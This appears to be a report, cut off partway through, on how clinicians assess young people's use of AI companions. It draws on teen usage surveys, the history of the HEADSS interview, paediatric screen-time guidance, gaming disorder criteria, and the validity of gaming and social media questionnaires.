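# Asking young people about AI companions in clinical assessment

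## AI companions and the basic terms of clinical assessment

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for friendship, emotional support, roleplay or romance. Some companies build products for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT can also be a companion. A teenager may use it both for algebra homework and to talk about a quarrel with a friend. Paediatricians, psychiatrists and therapists already ask young patients about games and social media, and since 2025 some of their colleagues have urged them to ask about AI companions too. Two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist, writing in UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, published guidelines for clinicians in 2025. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers psychiatrists a structured set of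 interview questions.

Researchers use the terms "reliance", "dependence" and "problematic use" loosely. In this report, reliance means regularly turning to an AI system for comfort, company or decisions, and does not imply harm. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or distressing to lose, though the threshold varies between studies. Problematic use is use that a person cannot control well and that damages sleep, school, relationships or health.

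### Three kinds of system

Character.AI and Replika are companionship products. Character.AI lets people talk with virtual characters, and Replika is designed to encourage a long-running relationship. ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants designed for conversation on almost any subject, but some people use them for company or support. Wysa and Woebot are mental health chatbots built to take users through structured psychological exercises, many from cognitive behavioural therapy.

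Hudon and colleagues warn against assuming that evidence about one of these categories holds for another. The clinicians at UMass Chan Medical School point to a trial in which college students had fewer depressive symptoms after using Woebot for two weeks. Because Woebot is a therapy program and the participants were young adults, the trial gives no reason to expect that ChatGPT will reduce a 13-year-old's depressive symptoms. In a survey of 1,006 university students who used Replika, a small subgroup credited the app with interrupting suicidal thoughts. Replika is designed for closeness, and Hudon and colleagues caution against extending this finding to general assistants.

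Findings of harm are just as hard to generalise. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts describe lost sleep, falling grades and strained friendships. But the researchers had searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "craving", so the posts illustrate the problems teenagers can have with roleplay characters, not how common those problems are. They are even weaker evidence about teenagers who ask Gemini to calm them down before an exam.

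The type of product does not determine how people use it. People can find exchanges with any of these systems emotionally meaningful, whatever the designers intended, so Hudon and colleagues want clinicians to assess both the specific system and how the person uses it. For clinical purposes, a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night has an AI companion, although studies of Replika may still be a poor guide to how this use will affect the teenager.

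### How many young people use them

Much of the press coverage repeats the figure that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for Common Sense Media, which studies children's media and campaigns on it. A few months later, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that 64% used chatbots of any sort.

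Newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media ran one in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It published another in October, and the AI results appear in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed pupils in schools and districts already enrolled with it, according to *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported the results. In the table, quotation marks show exact wording.

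| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more; 13% daily |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Do you "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai?" | 64% yes; 28% daily |
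| Common Sense Media | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | "Have you ever used...?", with AI chatbots on the list | 67% overall; 58% at ages 9–12, 71% at 13–15, 77% at 16–17 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published 27 October 2026 | 1,211 US children aged 9–17 | Use of AI chatbots or companions in free time | 65% overall; nearly half at ages 9–12, 77% of teenagers |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025 to April 2026 | More than 5,500 pupils in 21 US schools and districts | Any use of an AI chatbot | 90% |

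The 2025 survey of companion use came before the 2025 survey of chatbot use, yet it produced the higher figure. Companion use ought to be less common, since nearly every companion is a chatbot and a lot of chatbot use is for homework.

The survey's definition of companions probably explains much of this. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions were "like digital friends or characters" and that the survey was not about homework helpers, but that ChatGPT or Claude could count if a person used them as companions. Robb later wondered, in an email to Education Week (2025), whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he still thought many young people were using companions.

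Differences in question wording and sample quality may also have contributed. "How often do you" invites a yes more readily than "do you ever". EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) lists 719 respondents from a panel recruited by probability sampling and 341 from one that was not. It is safest to read the 72% as a ceiling, since it counts teenagers who had at least once tried something they took to be an AI companion.

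The figures are much lower when surveys ask about purpose. When Robb and Mann asked the same teenagers how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and 33% chose any social purpose, from practising conversation to romance. Only 12% chose emotional or mental health support. Pew asked its sample a similar question, and McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The two surveys differ by eight points on the broad question, but both found 12% for emotional support. The match may be partly luck, because the wordings differ, but for a clinician 12% was a better guide to 2025 than either headline figure.

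The figure seems to have risen sharply by March 2026. In that month's survey, 37% of children who used AI, or about 32% of all children asked, said they had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". The share rose with age, from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Some of the rise may be real, but discussing a personal problem covers far more than getting emotional support, and the 37% includes the 14% of users who did it "less than once a month". Only 5% did it daily. When Common Sense Media also asked whom children would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

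Surveys that ask about help or advice tend to fall in between. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* found that about 21% of 39,761 pupils in Grades 4 to 12, across four school boards, had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or for relationship advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) similarly found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked one for mental health advice. The Jed Foundation's figure is far higher, with nearly two-thirds of its pupils turning to chatbots for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety, as well as for homework, according to NPR. That figure pools several kinds of use, and schools that sign up with a suicide-prevention charity are not nationally representative.

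Wording also matters for the youngest children. The share of 9- to 12-year-olds who had used a chatbot was 58% in March and "nearly half" in October. The difference is probably due to the October survey's question, which covered free time and so left out the classroom. Even so, that survey found use among 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% used Gemini and 9% used Character.AI. Heavy attachment to AI companions looks uncommon. Among the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less.

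### What under-18s can use in late 2026

Character.AI used to admit anyone aged 13 or over, or 16 or over in the European Union. Namvarpour and colleagues note that it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and it now requires age verification. The company has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on 24 October 2026 in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. A service can keep running after its company goes bankrupt, so clinicians may meet older teenagers who still have accounts as well as younger ones who lost a favourite character a year ago.

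Replika and Nomi, a similar product, are officially for adults only. In 2025, Robb and Mann judged the age checks on such platforms ineffective because they relied on users to state their own age.

Teenagers can still use general assistants, with new limits. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 that restricts content about suicide and self-harm as well as romantic or sexual chat. Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that OpenAI also stops it from suggesting that it has personal feelings. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the company is moving every user it can detect as under 18 onto this version. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult presumably keeps the adult version.

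The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but the figures for nine-year-olds show that this is a weak barrier. The clinicians at UMass Chan add that teenagers often get round safety restrictions and can find open-ended chat in many other places. A 15-year-old can still confide in a general assistant, or reach a companion app by giving a false age. The new limits also make the research dated, because OpenAI has changed ChatGPT for teenagers since they described it in 2025 surveys.

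### History-taking, screening and diagnosis

A clinician can do three quite different things with a young person's use of AI.

- **History-taking** means asking open questions that help the clinician understand a patient's life. It produces no score. A doctor who asks a tired 14-year-old what the hour before sleep looks like, and hears about long talks with ChatGPT, is taking a history.
- **Screening** means giving a standard test to people who have not complained of a problem, to find those who need a fuller assessment. A school nurse who has every pupil read letters off an eye chart is screening.
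- **Diagnosis** is the judgement, after a full assessment, that a person has a particular condition. An optometrist who examines a pupil with blurred vision and finds short-sightedness has made a diagnosis.

Open questions, screening tests and diagnoses need different amounts of proof. An open question can be worth asking just because it starts a useful conversation. A screening test sorts people, so someone has to measure how often it sorts them wrongly. A diagnosis needs agreed criteria, and it can stay in a child's school and medical records for years.

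The framework by Hudon and colleagues covers how and why a patient uses AI, the patient's attachment to it, any effect on beliefs or safety, and the effect on daily life. They drew it from a reading of the literature, without statistical testing, and they state that it is neither a screening instrument nor a diagnostic tool. Nobody has shown that a clinic could turn the answers into a valid score.

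### How to judge a test

Reliability is consistency. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight twice within a minute.

Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test in tiny print partly measures eyesight, even if the marks are consistent. The March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media reported signs of "AI dependency" in 29% of young AI users, counting anyone who gave at least one of three answers: that a month without AI would be hard, that homework was difficult to start or finish without it, or that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. The 29% could therefore include both a child who is stuck on an essay and a child who feels that nobody else understands them. The report presents the count "for descriptive purposes", which is fair, but it would have poor validity as a measure of clinical dependence.

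Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly identifies. A smoke alarm that sounds at almost every real fire has high sensitivity. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, and an alarm has high specificity if it stays quiet when someone burns toast.

Questionnaires usually have a cut-off, the score at or above which a person counts as a likely case. Positive predictive value is the share of people scoring at or above it who really have the condition. For the smoke alarm, it is the share of alerts that turn out to be fires. Even a good alarm can give mostly false alerts, because kitchens see far more toast than fires. A good questionnaire has the same problem when the condition is rare, so its positive predictive value can be acceptable in a specialist clinic but very low in a school.

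## How clinicians came to ask about gaming and social media

Clinicians came to ask about games and social media in two ways. Doctors who treat teenagers have for decades used a general interview about home, school, friends and drugs, and they gradually added questions about screens. Psychiatrists, meanwhile, proposed that some heavy gaming was an addiction and wrote criteria that a clinician could count. The interview is for taking a history, while the criteria are for making a diagnosis. Much of the advice to "screen" young people for social media problems borrows from both, and the people giving it seldom make clear which they mean.

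### The HEADSS interview

The HEADSS interview organises the psychosocial history, the part of a consultation that deals with a patient's life and relationships. Its name stands for home, education, activities, drugs, sexuality, and suicide and depression. According to *Getting into adolescent heads* (Goldenring and Rosen, 2004), the physician Henry Berman worked out its structure in 1972. Eric Cohen refined it while training in adolescent medicine in Los Angeles, and he and John Goldenring published an article on it in 1988.

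The letters are in a deliberate order. The interview starts with home and school, which teenagers expect a doctor to ask about, and reaches sex and suicide once doctor and teenager have some rapport. Goldenring and Rosen want parents out of the room, because teenagers disclose less in front of them. They also prefer open questions such as "Tell me about school", which may get a story, to "How are you doing in school?", which gets the answer "fine".

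The 2004 revision of the HEADSS interview added a second E for eating and a third S for safety, because the first article had paid little attention to obesity, eating disorders, injuries and violence. A practised clinician can complete HEEADSSS in about 20 minutes. Screens already had a small place in it. Under activities, the clinician could ask: "How much TV do you watch in a week? How about video games?" Another question, under eating, covered meals in front of the television or computer. The interview did not yet include a question about what happened on screen.

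That changed in 2014, when the physicians Klein, Goldenring and Adelman revised the interview because of the internet in *HEEADSSS 3.0*, published in Contemporary Pediatrics. They wrote that since 2004 nearly all teenagers had gained internet access, and three-quarters used mobile phones. They also cited an estimate that media might contribute to 10% to 20% of any specific health problem. A single range for every health problem is too imprecise to be strong evidence, but the case for asking did not depend on it. If teenagers were meeting friends, bullies and strangers online, an interview about their social lives had to cover their time online.

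Sydney Children's Hospitals Network's *First line questions by category* includes electronic media in the interview. The opening questions about activities include one about hours of screen use, followed by "Do you wish you spent less time on these things?" If there is reason to explore further, the clinician can ask "Have you messaged photos or texts that you have later regretted?" or "How do you feel after playing video games?"

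The list has no separate section on media. A question about phones in the bedroom is under home, one about being picked on online is under suicide and depression, and one about meeting an online contact in person is under safety. In this arrangement, the internet is a place where ordinary teenage troubles happen, so a clinician who hears about online bullying follows it up as bullying.

Klein, Goldenring and Adelman also treated heavy use as a clue that the clinician still had to interpret. Long hours of gaming might point to absent parents, avoided homework or "addictive behavior". Constant messaging might be harmful, or it might connect a teenager to a healthy peer group they could not find nearby. The interview has no total score, although its developers recommend using short scored tests for drug use and depression alongside it.

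In 2018 Danielle Clark, then a medical student at Baylor College of Medicine, and two colleagues proposed a fourth S for social media. Healio's *Social media use proposed as addition to adolescent psychosocial screening* (2018) lists their questions for patients over 11. The questions cover which sites patients use, for how long, whether they think it is too much, how it affects their self-confidence, and any experience of cyberbullying, sexting or sexual approaches. The argument relied heavily on a comparison with addiction. According to Norton Healthcare's summary, unhealthy social media use "may mirror addiction", so doctors might need to manage it with methods from substance abuse care.

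Unlike the earlier questions, one of these had a threshold. An answer of more than 120 minutes a day counted as concerning and could lead to a follow-up visit, a family media plan or a referral. But Clark and her colleagues also reported that teenage girls averaged 142 minutes a day, so the average girl would have given a concerning answer. A doctor can ask about time without doing harm, but a fixed threshold turns the question into a screening test, and this one would have flagged many girls with nothing wrong.

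### From two hours a day to the five Cs

The American Academy of Pediatrics had run into the same difficulty with its own time limit. Its early advice was about television. In 1999 it told paediatricians to urge parents to avoid television for children under two, according to *Media use by children younger than 2 years* (2011). Concern about obesity then led the academy to add questions for older children. American Medical News (2011) reported that it wanted paediatricians to ask how long a child spent with screens each day, and whether the house had a television or an unmonitored internet connection. The academy also wanted parents to limit non-educational screen time to two hours a day.

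By the time the American Academy of Pediatrics published *Children, Adolescents, and the Media* (2013), clinicians had two set questions for every well-child visit (the American term for a routine check-up): how much recreational screen time the child has each day, and whether there is a television or an internet-connected device in the bedroom. They were to take a longer media history for children who were aggressive, overweight, using drugs or struggling at school. A fair amount of research supported the bedroom question, linking bedroom televisions to obesity, substance use and exposure to sexual content.

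The question about hours was less useful. The academy now advised limiting entertainment to one to two hours a day, but the same document reported that television alone took up more than four hours of a child's day. A paediatrician who asked about hours would have found nearly every child over the limit and learned little about which ones needed help.

The evidence for the limit was also weak. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Media Use in School-Aged Children and Adolescents* (2016) traces the limit partly to a study of television viewing from 1986 to 1990. Adolescents who watched more than five hours a day had almost five times the odds of being overweight, compared with those who watched two hours or less. This comparison cannot show that harm begins at two hours, and the study did not cover other uses of screens, such as texting a friend.

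In 2016 the academy dropped its single two-hour limit for school-aged children and teenagers. It still told parents to set consistent limits on hours, but to fit them to the child. Moreno, a lead author of the 2016 statement, explains in a slide in *Media use in school-aged children and adolescents* that there was "no definitive evidence" to support one number. The two-hour rule had been gone for almost ten years by 2026, though some coverage of the academy's newest guidance implies that it lasted until then.

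The academy replaced it with a family media plan, an online tool that parents and children use to agree on their own rules. Moreno and colleagues tested the plan in a randomised trial with 1,520 parent-child pairs. Two months later, families who had received the plan were no better at engaging with their media rules than the other families. The academy has since redesigned the tool, but the trial is still a caution that sensible advice can fail to change what families do.

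The American Academy of Pediatrics' current policy is *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and colleagues), published online on 20 January 2026 and in the February issue of *Pediatrics*. It replaces the academy's earlier guidance on media (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026). The "digital ecosystem" includes television, games, social media and apps. It also includes artificial intelligence, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *AAP calls for system-level changes to improve children's digital media environments* (2026). The policy sets no general time limit. It does still advise limiting screens for children 18 months and younger (Florida State University, *FSU psychologist offers guidance on new screen time recommendations for children*).

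In *Strict Screen-Time Limits?* (Prothero, 2026), Cori Cross, a paediatrician who helped write the guidance, explained the objection to a fixed limit. Teenagers take school notes, check the weather and talk to their grandmothers on screens. Parents cannot separate entertainment from the rest, so many give up on limits altogether. Munzer and colleagues also put much of the responsibility on companies, whose endless feeds and autoplay keep children online longer than they intended.

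The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the five Cs for conversations with families. Its Center of Excellence on Social Media and Youth Mental Health had developed them by 2024, building on three Cs from the journalist Lisa Guernsey. The explanations below follow the academy's *How to Use the 5 Cs of Media Use*, and the sample questions come from its *Social media screening questions for electronic medical record systems*.

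| C | What the clinician wants to find out | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Child | How media affects this particular child, with this temperament or diagnosis. Social media may feed one anxious teenager's fears and give another a group of friends. | "How are you feeling about your media and technology use lately?" |
| Content | What the child watches, plays or reads, and whether it is violent, commercial or unrealistic about bodies. | "Have you experienced any negative or scary content lately?" |
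| Calm | Whether media is the child's only way to settle strong feelings or fall asleep. | "What are other ways you can help calm yourself after a stressful day?" |
| Crowding out | What media has displaced, such as sleep, time outdoors or time with family. | Is media use "crowding out any important activities lately"? |
| Communication | Whether the child talks about media with parents or other trusted adults. | "Who can you talk to?" |

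Asking what gaming or social media crowds out works better than the older question about hours. A boy who plays for three hours on a Saturday after football spends more time gaming than one who plays for an hour at two in the morning before school, but the second boy is losing sleep. The academy tells clinicians to ask about the displaced activity instead of the hours, partly because families may be keener to restore that activity than to reduce screen time.

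Clinicians do not have to cover all five Cs at each visit. They are meant to raise one when the conversation offers an opening, such as calm when a parent mentions bedtime. The Cs are not scored and do not separate likely cases from other children.

The academy's position on screening is less clear. Munzer writes in *Helping Kids Thrive in a Digital World* that health professionals "must take an active role in screening for digital health symptoms". But when a clinic asked the academy for an evidence-based social media questionnaire for its electronic records, the academy replied that it endorsed no specific tool. It mentioned the fourth-S questions and PRIUSS-3, a three-item test for risky internet use with an 18-item version for those who score high. It then recommended a more balanced conversation than either provides. The 2026 policy is firmer that clinicians who find problematic use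 should screen for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, anxiety or depression. These are established diagnoses, and one of them may explain the media use.

### Gaming as a disorder

The second route began in 2013 with DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The association described "internet gaming disorder" as persistent and recurrent use of the internet to play games, leading to clinically significant impairment or distress. A person qualifies by showing at least five of nine signs within 12 months:

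1. preoccupation with games;
2. withdrawal symptoms, such as irritability or sadness, when gaming stops;
3. tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time playing;
4. failed attempts to control the gaming;
5. loss of interest in earlier hobbies;
6. continued heavy gaming despite knowing that it causes problems;
7. deceiving family members, therapists or others about how much one plays;
8. gaming to escape or relieve a bad mood;
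9. risking or losing an important relationship, job or educational opportunity because of games.

Withdrawal and tolerance come from the study of drugs, and many of the other criteria resemble those for gambling disorder. The association listed internet gaming disorder among the manual's conditions for further study, not its official diagnoses, and kept it there in the 2022 revision. The criteria for those conditions are meant for research, not clinical use.

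In 2016, the American Academy of Pediatrics told paediatricians to know about screening tools for internet gaming disorder and problematic internet use. It said that DSM-5 listed both as conditions for further research, but DSM-5 listed only the gaming disorder. The academy also wrote that up to 8.5% of Americans aged 8 to 18 met the criteria for that disorder. The figure came from a 2009 study of "pathological video-game use", published four years before the criteria existed.

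The World Health Organization went further and made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11, the eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Its member states adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it came into effect on 1 January 2022. Some researchers objected that the organisation had acted before there was enough evidence. Countries adopt the new edition at their own pace, and the United States still uses a modified version of ICD-10.

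ICD-11 has a shorter definition, which covers online and offline games, and a patient must meet every part of it. The patient has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area. It must normally last 12 months, though a clinician can diagnose it sooner if the symptoms are severe and the patient meets every other requirement. A separate entry, hazardous gaming, covers play that raises the risk of harm but isn't a disorder.

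Both definitions mention impairment but handle it differently. DSM-5 requires impairment or distress "as indicated by" five or more signs, so the signs count as evidence of impairment or distress. Only the ninth sign is mainly about serious damage to a person's life, and a person can have five signs without it.

A 15-year-old might think about a game in lessons, sulk when it is time to stop, play more than last year, play to forget a bad day and lie to her parents about the hours. She might also have good marks, close friends and enough sleep. A questionnaire that adds up the signs would count five and class her as a likely case, though a careful psychiatrist would hesitate. The ICD-11 requirements are harder to meet and harder to turn into a quick checklist. A clinician would have to find that she had lost control of her gaming, that it had displaced other parts of her life and that she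 kept going despite the consequences, and would also have to find marked distress or significant impairment.

Neither definition came with an official test. In 2022, Carragher, Billieux and colleagues described in the journal *Addiction* a World Health Organization project to develop international screening and diagnostic instruments for gaming and gambling disorders. By then, research groups had written many questionnaires of their own. These varied in quality, and most were based on the DSM-5 signs.

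### Social media: screening without a diagnosis

Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 includes a social media disorder. DSM-5 describes excessive use of social media, such as Facebook, as not analogous to internet gaming disorder. Adding it would require a separate body of research. ICD-11 has a residual category for other disorders due to addictive behaviours, where a clinician could in principle place a severe case, but it has no criteria specific to social media.

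One reason for the difference is that the gaming proposal had a body of research behind it, much of it on young men in Asia. Another is that "social media use" covers many different activities, which makes it difficult to write criteria for a single disorder. For example, one teenager may message two close friends all evening while another uses the same app to scroll through images of strangers' bodies.

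The American Psychological Association, a different body from the psychiatric association that shares its initials and publishes DSM-5, nevertheless recommended screening. Its *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023) states that adolescents "should be routinely screened for signs of 'problematic social media use'". The advisory describes this as use that can impair their daily roles and routines and may bring a risk of more serious psychological harm over time.

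The advisory lists six indicators:

- using social media despite wanting to stop, or despite realising that it interferes with necessary tasks;
- making excessive efforts to secure constant access;
- having strong cravings, or missing social media so much that it disrupts other activities;
- repeatedly staying on for longer than intended;
- lying to keep access;
- losing or disrupting important relationships or educational opportunities.

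The panel's list of indicators includes lying and lost relationships, which are also among the gaming signs. Craving, staying on too long and working hard for access are closer to the DSM-5 criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. The list omits tolerance and using media to escape a bad mood, which is probably an improvement, since looking at a phone after a bad day is normal. The panel did not say how many indicators make a likely case, named no questionnaire or cut-off, and gave only one reference for the list.

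The advisory did not present its advice as a standard of care, and a note states that the recommendations "are not professional practice guidelines". It also states that social media is neither inherently beneficial nor inherently harmful, that findings of cause and effect are rare, and that the long-term associations are largely unknown. These caveats are reasonable for a young field, but they fit poorly with the advice that young people be "routinely screened", because screening needs strong evidence.

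The panel may have meant something looser. Michigan Public (2023) quoted Evans, speaking for the association, who turned the indicators into questions for parents, such as "Do they lie so they can engage with it?" On that reading, screening means parents watching for signs at home, which needs much less evidence than a test for every adolescent. A clinic that took the panel's sentence about screening literally would have had to choose its own questionnaire.

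British psychiatrists approached the subject through history-taking. In 2009, Jane Morris and a colleague published "Time to start taking an internet history?" in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. The profession's official advice came in 2019, in the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Psychiatrists should consider impact of social media on all children they assess*. The College wanted clinicians to find out early whether social media was adding to a child's distress, but acknowledged that research on its benefits and harms was badly lacking. In *Young minds online* (Morris, 2023), Morris was still urging psychiatrists to look at how patients use the internet "in a spirit of curiosity and collaboration".

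The Royal College of Psychiatrists' full report, *Technology use and the mental health of children and young people*, followed in January 2020. It looks beyond screen time, the usual subject of such reports, to harmful content, bullying, the potential for addiction, and children who already have mental health problems. It also includes practical guidance for clinicians. Part of the background was the suicide of Molly Russell, a teenager who had viewed harmful content online, and her father supported the report. Her case shows why clinicians need to ask about content separately, since a clinician who asked such a patient only about hours could miss the material that mattered most.

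The British advice needs less proof than the American advisory does, because it concerns history-taking rather than screening. A child in a psychiatric assessment already has a problem, and the psychiatrist is looking for anything that may contribute to it. If a question about social media turns up nothing, the psychiatrist moves on without labelling the child on the basis of a score.

### How often clinicians ask

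Few figures exist on how many clinicians ask young people about gaming and social media. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *How to ask young people about social media use* (2022), an infographic on a British health-service training site, shows clinicians how to fit social media into the HEADSSS interview. Training materials and recommendations like this show what their producers want clinicians to do, which may be far from what happens in an ordinary appointment.

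Lack of time is an obstacle. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Curbing media use must be a priority* says that paediatricians may find it hard to fit advice about media into a check-up. A full HEEADSSS interview takes about 20 minutes even with practice, and its developers accept that no one can cover everything in a single visit. Media questions have to share that time with questions about suicide, drugs and violence at home.

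Doctors' own habits may also affect the advice they give. Research from 2004 found that paediatricians who watched more television were less likely to advise families to follow the American Academy of Pediatrics' recommendations. The Academy cited this research in 2013 when it asked its members to examine how much media they used.

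## What gaming and social media questionnaires measure

A patient can fill in a nine-item questionnaire in the waiting room, so it appeals to a clinician who has no time for a long interview. Researchers have written dozens of these questionnaires for gaming and social media, and based most of them on a list of the signs of drug addiction.

### Turning drug criteria into questions

Many social media questionnaires follow the components model of addiction, which the psychologist Mark Griffiths adapted from earlier work. In this model, all addictions, whether to a drug or an activity, share six features: salience, tolerance, mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict. The nine DSM-5 signs of internet gaming disorder overlap heavily with these features, as *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) shows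 by comparing the two lists.

Researchers write each question on these scales by taking a feature of drug addiction and replacing the drug with the activity. The Social Media Disorder Scale adapts the DSM-5 signs of gaming disorder into nine yes-or-no questions about the past year. The table paraphrases six of the questions.

| Feature | In a drinker | The social media question |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking constantly about the next drink | Have you regularly been unable to think of anything but the next chance to use social media? |
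| Tolerance | Needing more alcohol for the same effect | Have you regularly felt dissatisfied because you wanted more time on it? |
| Mood modification | Drinking to change how one feels | Have you often used it to escape bad feelings? |
| Relapse | Going back to heavy drinking after cutting down | Have you tried to spend less time on it and failed? |
| Withdrawal | Feeling ill without alcohol | Have you often felt bad when you could not use it? |
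| Conflict | Fighting with family over drink | Have you had serious conflict with your parents or siblings over it? |

The other three questions are about arguments, lying about time spent online, and neglected hobbies or sport.

Addiction criteria can change meaning when questionnaires apply them to social media. A drinker's tolerance is a change in the body's response to alcohol. But a 13-year-old whose parents allow her half an hour of Instagram a day may want more time from the first week. She would then answer yes to the tolerance question even though her response to Instagram hasn't changed.

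The best-known gaming scale, the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short-Form (IGDS9-SF), has one item for each DSM-5 sign (*In search of the optimum structural model for Internet Gaming Disorder*). In one item, players report whether they become more irritable, anxious or sad when they try to cut down or stop (*Internet gaming disorder behaviours*). They answer each item from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), so totals range from 9 to 45.

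The last step is to set a cut-off, and researchers who use the IGDS9-SF have chosen different ones. *Exploring Gender Differences in Internet Addiction and Psychological Factors*, a Spanish study, used a total score of 21, while *Latent Profiles of Motivational and Regulatory Systems*, a study of Chinese students, used 32. *Internalizing and externalizing pathways to internet gaming disorder* instead required at least five answers of "very often", regardless of the total.

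A teenager who gives the middle answer to all nine items scores 27. He is a likely case at a cut-off of 21, but not at a cut-off of 32 or under the five-item rule. His friend, who answers "very often" to five items and "never" to four, scores 29, only two points more, but she is a likely case under the five-item rule.

These differences can affect how many clinic patients screen positive. *The rate of patients screened positive for gaming disorder/Internet gaming disorder* describes 203 adolescents at a psychiatric clinic in Sapporo who answered another DSM-5 questionnaire, the ten-item IGDT-10. The original scoring classed 3.9% as positive, while a modified scoring of the same answers classed 27.1% as positive.

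### PRIUSS and its short form

The Problematic and Risky Internet Use Screening Scale (PRIUSS), which the American Academy of Pediatrics has mentioned without endorsing, is less closely tied to a list of drug criteria. According to *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use*, its 18 items are about the past six months and fall into three groups: social consequences, emotional consequences, and risky or impulsive use. Some items cover preferring to socialise online, feeling irritated without the internet, and losing sleep by using it at night. *College Student Problematic Internet Use and Digital Communication Medium Used With Parents* treats a total score of 25 or more as a sign of risk.

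The short form, PRIUSS-3, has one item each on anxiety, withdrawal and losing motivation to do other things. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 4 ("very often"), and *Associations Between Psychosocial Measures and Digital Media Use Among Transgender Youth* gives the cut-off as 3 out of 12. A teenager can reach it by answering "rarely" three times. In *The Role of Mental Well-Being and Perceived Parental Supportiveness*, a study of adolescents and their parents, the average score was 4.72, which is above the cut-off.

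A low threshold makes sense if high scorers then complete the full version, as *Measuring Problematic Internet Use, Internet Gaming Disorder, and Social Media Addiction* describes. A busy clinic that stopped after three items would be treating a very loose screen as a full assessment.

### Consistency, factors and stability

*Screening and assessment tools for gaming disorder* (King, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) is the most comprehensive review of the gaming scales. It covers 320 studies with 462,249 participants, which used 32 different questionnaires. Researchers had introduced about 2.5 new questionnaires a year since 2013. Most teams tested only their own, and no questionnaire was clearly the best.

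The scales had good internal consistency, meaning that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. *Psychometric Properties of the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short-Form (IGDS9-SF)*, a later systematic review of the leading scale, covered 21 studies and 15 language versions. It also found adequate consistency overall, although some items fitted poorly with the rest.

However, consistency is an easy test to pass. Nine questions about loving football would also produce consistent answers, but a high score wouldn't be a sign of illness. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues cite a satirical study of "addiction" to spending time with friends offline, which classed 69% of its real participants as addicted.

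Researchers also use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for the underlying traits, or factors, behind a pattern of answers. If one factor explains the pattern well, it is reasonable to add the items into a single total. King and colleagues counted 47 analyses that supported one factor in gaming scales and three that supported two. But most of the teams had assumed a single factor and only checked whether it fitted. Researchers had explored the structure in one group of people and then confirmed it in another for only nine of the questionnaires.

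The Social Media Disorder Scale has been tested on larger and better samples. *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents* (Boer, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a nationally representative sample of 6,626 Dutch adolescents and found one factor. The scale was most precise at moderate to high scores, where a screening test needs precision. *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale using network analysis* (Šablatúrová, Rečka and Blinka, 2022) tested it on 13,377 Czech adolescents and found one dominant factor, but also clusters within it. For example, preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal went together, as did arguments, conflict and lying.

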